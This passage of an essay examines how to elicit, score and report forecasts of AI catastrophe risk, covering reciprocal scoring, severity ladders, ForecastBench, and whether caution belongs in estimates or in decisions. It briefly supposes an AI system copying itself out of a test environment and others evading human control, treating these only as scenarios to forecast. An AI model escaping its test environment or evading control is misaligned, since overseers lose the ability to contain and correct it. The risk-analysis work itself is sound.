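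Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters, as measured by a Brier-type score, would win $100. A second group could win the same prize for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that a random draw would decide its prizes.

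On the main measure, where lower is better, median errors were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The Brier and reciprocal groups were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used five points from each person's forecast distribution, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group but better than the control group.

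This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate effort, but much weaker evidence that it produces accurate forecasts of catastrophes. The participants were trying to match superforecasters whom the researchers rewarded for accuracy against real outcomes. A panel forecasting AI catastrophes in 2100 would have no such group to match. The model Karger and colleagues use to justify the method also assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average and that their errors are independent. If all the forecasters share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards them for keeping it.

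The incentive to conform can be strong. In the same model, the best report is a weighted average of the forecaster's own estimate and the report they expect from others. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5%, expects the others to say 0.5%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about being right does best by reporting 0.95%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend forecasters with strong track records, reasoning that nobody will expect bias from them. But forecasters with good records on elections could still share a bias about AI.

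Private information causes a related problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from evidence the other team doesn't have. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%. Large teams don't help with confidential test results, so an assessor inside an AI company who had seen an alarming result would score best by ignoring it.

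The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030, and forecasters with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. But better reciprocal scores may not reflect greater accuracy. Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, which could explain their advantage.

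### Smaller harms and earlier questions

Smaller harms are more common, so a grader can score forecasts about them sooner. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. Experts also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert medians gives about a 16% chance by 2031, a forecast that a grader could score within five years.

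A severity ladder extends this idea by having forecasters give the probability that harm will exceed each of several levels. As with the threshold-weighted weather score, the total score stays proper if the grader fixes the levels and weights in advance and the forecasts don't affect the outcomes.

The levels need consistent definitions. Under AIRO, a harm can reach a level through deaths, illness or economic damage, and 100,000 deaths are treated as equivalent to $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. The thresholds in the Delphi study equate to $100,000 per death, and LEAP's to $2 billion per death. Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors within one level of their scale might not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. A company could look safe on one scale and dangerous on another because the scales use different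 dollar values per death.

Estimating the probability of the top level from the lower ones also requires an assumption about how quickly probability falls as severity rises. LEAP's experts gave 62% for the smaller harm and 2% for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, both by 2050. If the probability falls by the same factor for every tenfold increase in deaths, that factor is about 1.6 (ignoring the events that qualify through damage alone). With a factor of 2, the same 62% would imply only a 0.4% chance of the catastrophe. A grader would need records of many mid-sized disasters to tell those factors apart.

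The factor may not be constant. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the smaller harms to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Forecasting those harms well doesn't show that someone can judge the risk from an AI system that tries to evade human control. Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe, in which case more small disasters might make a catastrophe less likely.

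Questions that resolve early can be informative without involving any harm. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. These questions were nine times as informative about AI extinction as the forecasting-platform questions they were compared with.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will copy itself out of a test environment by 2030, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 4% if it does and 0.25% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate of the risk is then 1%. By 2030 a grader can score the 20%, but most of the disagreement about catastrophe is over the 4% and the 0.25%, which remain untested. The question about self-copying is informative in the sense that its answer would change a forecaster's beliefs, whether or not the change is correct.

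The XPT's early results give reason not to rely on such questions alone. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for domain experts. Superforecasters also gave AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did reach that level by 2025. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk. But across all 38 resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks.

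### Does skill on ordinary questions carry over to catastrophes?

AIRO's case for trusting AI forecasts rests partly on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of forecasting accuracy. ForecastBench combines questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from a company called Cassi AI, scored better than the superforecaster median on the platform questions.

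Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, working mostly alone and with little updating, although teams usually do better than individuals. The institute extrapolates from those results and says the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems partly copy market prices. In earlier results, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 ForecastBench entrants, including the superforecaster median, and found that none beat the market price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. For a catastrophe in 2050, there may be no well-informed market price to copy.

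However, a contest with current human forecasters also found that the best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as elite human forecasters do. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

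A system could match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still be wrong about rare events by a factor of ten, because the Brier score barely penalizes a tenfold underestimate of a 1% risk.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that AI models with greater general ability can even forecast extremes worse. They asked up to 30 models for distributions of future values and compared the models' accuracy with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. In simulated strategy games, more capable models forecast better at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42). More capable models did better on yes/no questions about the same games, graded by Brier score.

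The more capable models had recognized rapid growth and raised their 90th percentiles to follow it, but the growth then ended. The same thing happened with simulated epidemics (−0.62), but not with series that grew in a straight line before crashing (+0.61). It also happened with real data on Covid-19, house prices, hyperinflation and 1,339 measles outbreaks, but not with influenza, which grew less explosively. Telling the models what the data described removed the problem for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. One model forecasting Brazilian prices gave a median about seven million times too high, even though it had written that a currency reform might end the inflation.

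These errors were overestimates of the 90th percentile of a growing quantity, so they don't show whether AI models give too high or too low a probability to an event with a one-in-200 chance. Newer models may also behave differently, because the models Merrill and colleagues tested scored between 114 and 155 on the capabilities index, while AIRO's models forecast a best score of 176 by March 2027.

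But the study is a reason for caution about how AIRO chooses its forecasters. AIRO takes the highest-scoring eligible models on that same capabilities index, one per model family, instead of the systems with the best forecasting records. Cassi is a specialized system that combines several models with its own method of searching for evidence, so its result doesn't test AIRO's ensemble. The institute planned to add questions about percentiles to ForecastBench in fall 2026, along with a new round of superforecasts. Those would help show whether the problem with upper tails persists, but a test of 90th percentiles would still leave forecasts of 0.47% largely unchecked.

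## Should caution go into the estimate or into the decision?

It usually works better for assessors to publish the probability they believe and leave the caution to the people who act on it, who can take precautions even when the probability is low. Assessors may be tempted to publish a higher number as a safety margin, because nobody may be able to check a forecast of an AI catastrophe for decades. Even without a safety margin, an honest estimate is often higher than people expect.

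### Counting caution twice

In the release example, the developer should delay any system whose risk is above 0.1%. That threshold is already low because a failure would cost $1 billion and a delay costs only $1 million. Suppose an assessor believes the risk is 0.05% but reports 0.5% to be safe, so the developer delays. Across 1,000 such systems, the delays would cost $1 billion and prevent an expected $500 million in losses.

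Inflation can help readers whose own thresholds are wrong, but they don't all need the same amount. Each of these readers should act when the probability exceeds 0.1%:

| Reader | Acts when the report exceeds | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator that has compared the costs | 0.1% | None |
| Developer that ignores risks below 1% | 1% | Multiply by 10 |
| Official who waits until failure is more likely than not | 50% | Multiply by 500 |
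| Customer who panics at one in 10,000 | 0.01% | Divide by 10 |

Every reader of a published report sees the same number. Inflating the estimate tenfold to correct the developer's decision makes the regulator delay needlessly whenever the assessor believes the probability is between 0.01% and 0.1%.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) used a similar argument in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* to say that scientists should supply probabilities and leave decisions to others. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs a higher probability than a vet inoculating a monkey, so no single verdict of "safe" suits both. Applying the strictest user's standard would be wrong for everybody else. If the scientist gives both the same probability, each can make the right decision.

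### What happened with cancer risks

US regulators built caution into their estimates of cancer risk. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) aimed for a "plausible upper bound" instead of a best estimate. The EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. For some estimates, it assumed that a person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It also used results from the most sensitive animals tested.

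The effects of these assumptions multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one, the estimate is 32 times too high. For one dry-cleaning chemical, analysts considered just two possible values for each of three factors, and their highest risk estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

Upper bounds exaggerate risks most where knowledge is poorest, so they can lead regulators to rank risks in the wrong order, which would not happen if every estimate were too high by the same factor. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a substance A that is twice as dangerous as a substance B. If the assessor overestimates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who then bans B may push people toward A and increase the number of cancers.

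Upper bounds can lead to the wrong choice even when the assessor describes the uncertainty correctly. Suppose one chemical has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a second has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second chemical's average risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first, but a regulator comparing upper bounds would choose the first as the safer one.

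Nichols and Zeckhauser show that many of the EPA's assumptions raised its risk estimates, but nobody could measure the total exaggeration because the true risks at low doses were unobservable. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputed that risk experts were too cautious.

It isn't always clear which error is the cautious one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving harmful drugs compared with withholding helpful ones. Exaggerating a drug's risks would make that imbalance worse.

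### The case for a cautious estimate

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't leave value judgments to others. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the problem of **inductive risk**.

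Rudner argued that reporting a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because a scientist who reports 0.1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1%. Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities. But he listed Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own position, and conceded that those difficulties might be fatal.

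AI risk assessors do face such choices when they decide whether a strange test result counts as an escape attempt, whether their tests revealed everything the system can do, and which routes to catastrophe to include. Leaving out a route in effect gives it a probability of zero. However, an assessor who is unsure between two options can average over them, as described earlier, instead of choosing the more frightening one. Values can still influence how much testing to do before publishing.

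Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. The conclusion seems right for an assessor who must call a risk "low" or "high", since the choice of word depends on how much risk is acceptable.

A more practical argument for inflating the estimate is that decision-makers ignore small numbers. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) used three laboratory experiments and a field study to examine a pattern in which people overestimate rare events when asked to judge them, but give them too little weight when making choices based on experience. A developer that has released dozens of systems without a disaster might likewise treat a 0.1% risk as zero. An assessor can make the risk much harder to ignore, without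 changing the estimate, by presenting it across many systems. If 1,000 systems each have an independent 0.1% chance of failure, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails.

### Can accuracy itself favor caution?

Some philosophers argue that a person who cares only about accuracy may still consider one kind of error worse than the other. In *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* (2019), Babic gives the example of a weather forecaster who worries more about underestimating the chance of a nearby tornado than about overestimating it. Babic represents this attitude with a score that gives a forecast probability q a loss of (1 − q)³ if the event happens and q²(3 − 2q)/2 if it doesn't.

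This is half the earlier score with weight 6(1 − c), so it is strictly proper. The asymmetry changes how bad it is to hold an inaccurate belief, but not which number to report. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Babic (2025) calls strict propriety "orthogonal" to this account.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose book Babic reviews there, brings in caution earlier. In his theory, a person's attitude to risk helps determine the probabilities they start with before seeing any evidence. They then update those probabilities by the usual rules.

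Starting probabilities can matter a lot when evidence is scarce. Suppose one assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, while another starts with an estimate of 1%, held as firmly as if it came from 100 earlier systems. After ten systems run without a failure, the first should report 8.3% and the second 0.9%. After 10,000 systems without a failure, both should report about 0.01%. The first assessor's 8.3% is honest, but readers need to know how much of it comes from the starting assumption.

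### Why an honest number can look inflated

Suppose an assessor thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The median is 0.1%, but the honest estimate to report is the mean, 0.37%.

If 3,000 systems were split equally among the three levels of risk, an average of 11.1 would fail, or 0.37%. The median risk implies only three failures. A developer with a risk threshold of 0.2% should delay these systems, but would release them if it relied on the median.

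Readers who hear that the middle estimate is 0.1% may suspect that an assessor who reports 0.37% has added a safety margin. Nichols and Zeckhauser make a similar point when they argue that regulators should use the mean. Their argument against upper bounds therefore does not support reporting the most likely value, which is usually lower than the mean.

The possibility that the whole model is wrong can raise an honest estimate even more. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.001%, but the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has missed something important, in which case the risk is 5%. The honest estimate is then about 0.051%, roughly 50 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

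Some people doubt that anyone can quantify uncertainty this deep. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". An assessor who shares this doubt might prefer to report a range, such as 0.01% to 1%.

Ranges are difficult to score because a range alone doesn't determine the decision. With a range of 0.01% to 1% and a threshold of 0.7%, a developer who uses the midpoint (0.505%) would release the system, while one who plans for the worst case (1%) would delay. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) builds on earlier proofs that no ordinary scoring rule can make an honest range strictly the best report.

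Singh and colleagues show that a forecaster can be given reason to report an honest range if the decision-maker explains how the range might be turned into a decision. The decision-maker has to pick one of several methods at random and reveal only the odds of using each, because a forecaster who knew the exact method could exploit it. The decision-maker also chooses how much weight to give the worst case.

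### How to ask for a cautious number

A grader who wants a cautious number can ask for one openly. For a quantity such as next year's AI incidents, the grader can request the **95% quantile**, the number that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 95% chance of not exceeding. If the forecaster reports q and the outcome is x, the **pinball loss** is:

- 0.95 · (x − q) if the outcome is above the report
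- 0.05 · (q − x) if it is below

Underestimating by one incident adds 19 times as much loss as overestimating by one. A report of 15 incidents has a loss of 9.5 if 25 occur and 0.5 if five occur.

Raising the report by one unit lowers the penalty by 0.95 if the outcome is higher and raises it by 0.05 if the outcome is lower. The expected changes cancel when the outcome has a 5% chance of being higher, so the best report is the 95% quantile. For example, a forecaster who expects ten independent incidents on average should report 15. Reporting 1,000 to be safe would give an average penalty of about 49.5.

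The constant ratio of 19 applies to the distance between the report and the observed outcome, so it is consistent with the earlier result that no proper score for probabilities can have a constant ratio. When the quantity varies smoothly, reporting a quantile slightly too low still causes nearly the same regret as reporting it too high by the same amount.

The pinball loss doesn't work for the probability of a single event. If the outcome can only be 0 or 1 and the forecaster believes its probability is p, the expected loss changes at a rate of 0.05 − p as the report rises. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting 0 if p is below 5% and 1 if it is above.

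For the same reason, a 95% quantile can fail to reflect the risk of a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills a million people next year and a 99% chance that it kills nobody, the 95% quantile of deaths is zero. A grader would have to ask for a quantile above 99% to capture this risk, and would then need hundreds of years of outcomes to check whether the forecasts were accurate. Quantiles are more useful for frequent harms, such as the yearly cost of AI-assisted fraud.

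### Severity and false alarms

Assessors may inflate their estimates without meaning to. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested whether the severity of an event affects how likely people think it is. Participants saw a picture showing the objective probability, so severity shouldn't have mattered. But when people's actions could influence the outcome, they rated a very bad outcome as more likely than a neutral one.

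One explanation is that people lean toward the error that would harm them less. Four later experiments with the same kind of picture found no similar effect for good outcomes. An AI catastrophe is both severe and partly under human control, so assessors may be prone to this bias, although experiments with simple pictures can't show how large the bias would be in an expert's forecast. If an assessor has already let severity raise the probability, a reader who also uses a low threshold because of the severity counts the severity twice.

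Inflated warnings can also reduce trust. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 students decide whether to salt roads before cold nights. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. Some students received advice from a computer program, which recommended salting when the chance was at least 20% in one version and at least 10% in another. The 10% threshold gives the same advice as doubling every probability and keeping the 20% threshold.

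Doubling the probabilities this way raised the number of false alarms from 29 to 38 and the share of warnings that were false from 64% to 68%. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the students who received more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, and the worse decisions are hard to interpret because the advice itself was worse. Telling students the chance of freezing improved their decisions and their willingness to follow advice more than reducing false alarms did.

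Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 other students play a similar game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. They assigned the students to eight groups of 30, and each student played 100 rounds. Some saw the probability of a loss, some saw a recommendation, and others saw both or neither.

In Bolton and Katok's game, recommendations worked better than probabilities when the best choice was the one students would have made without a forecast, but worse when the forecast called for a different choice. False alarms did more damage to recommendations, which Bolton and Katok attribute to their false certainty. Giving students both captured most of the benefits. An AI assessor could likewise publish an honest probability alongside a separate, cautious recommendation. But the probability of a loss averaged 50% in the game, so the results may not apply to risks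 of one in 1,000.

### Safety margins in AI risk models

Some AI risk models now avoid the compounding that distorted cancer estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from SaferAI, which its developers have tested mainly on AI-assisted cyberattacks. The method breaks a risk into factors such as the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success at each step and the damage from each attack. Experts give each factor a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and combines them.

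To see why this helps, suppose a risk is the product of five independent factors, each with a median of 1, a 95% quantile of 3 and a lognormal distribution (a common choice for quantities that vary by ratios). There are several ways to combine them:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply the medians | 1 |
| Take the mean of the product | 3 |
| Take the 95% quantile of the product | 12 |
| Multiply the 95% quantiles | 243 |

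An assessor who multiplies cautious values gets 243, but the risk has only about a 1-in-8,500 chance of being above that, so the product is much more extreme than any single assumption. Multiplying the medians gives only a third of the mean. A simulation can report the mean and the 95% quantile separately, so readers can see which number includes extra caution.

The result still depends on the experts' ranges. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used panels of AI models to estimate how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The average estimates were close to the measured success rates, but the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals, and the upper end of such a range isn't a reliable safety margin.

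The wording of a claim can also make it cautious in the wrong direction. Murray and colleagues give the example of being "90% confident" that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. That sets a lower bound on the damage, but a developer trying to show that a system is safe would need an upper bound, such as 90% confidence that the damage will stay below some amount.

Aviation regulation applies caution by setting a strict limit on how often failures may happen, so engineers don't have to exaggerate the probability of failure. Murray and colleagues cite a US rule that failures which would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours.

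The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also puts its safety margin into the decision. Developers estimate each major risk, then apply the margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. The margin is meant to cover uncertainties such as tests that miss some of what a system can do. An estimate may already account for some of these uncertainties, so a developer has to state which ones the margin covers. If a developer's limit is 0.1% and its margin is a factor of five, it should accept risks up to 0.02%. But if its assessors have also multiplied their estimates by five, it will reject any system whose risk they believe is above 0.004%.
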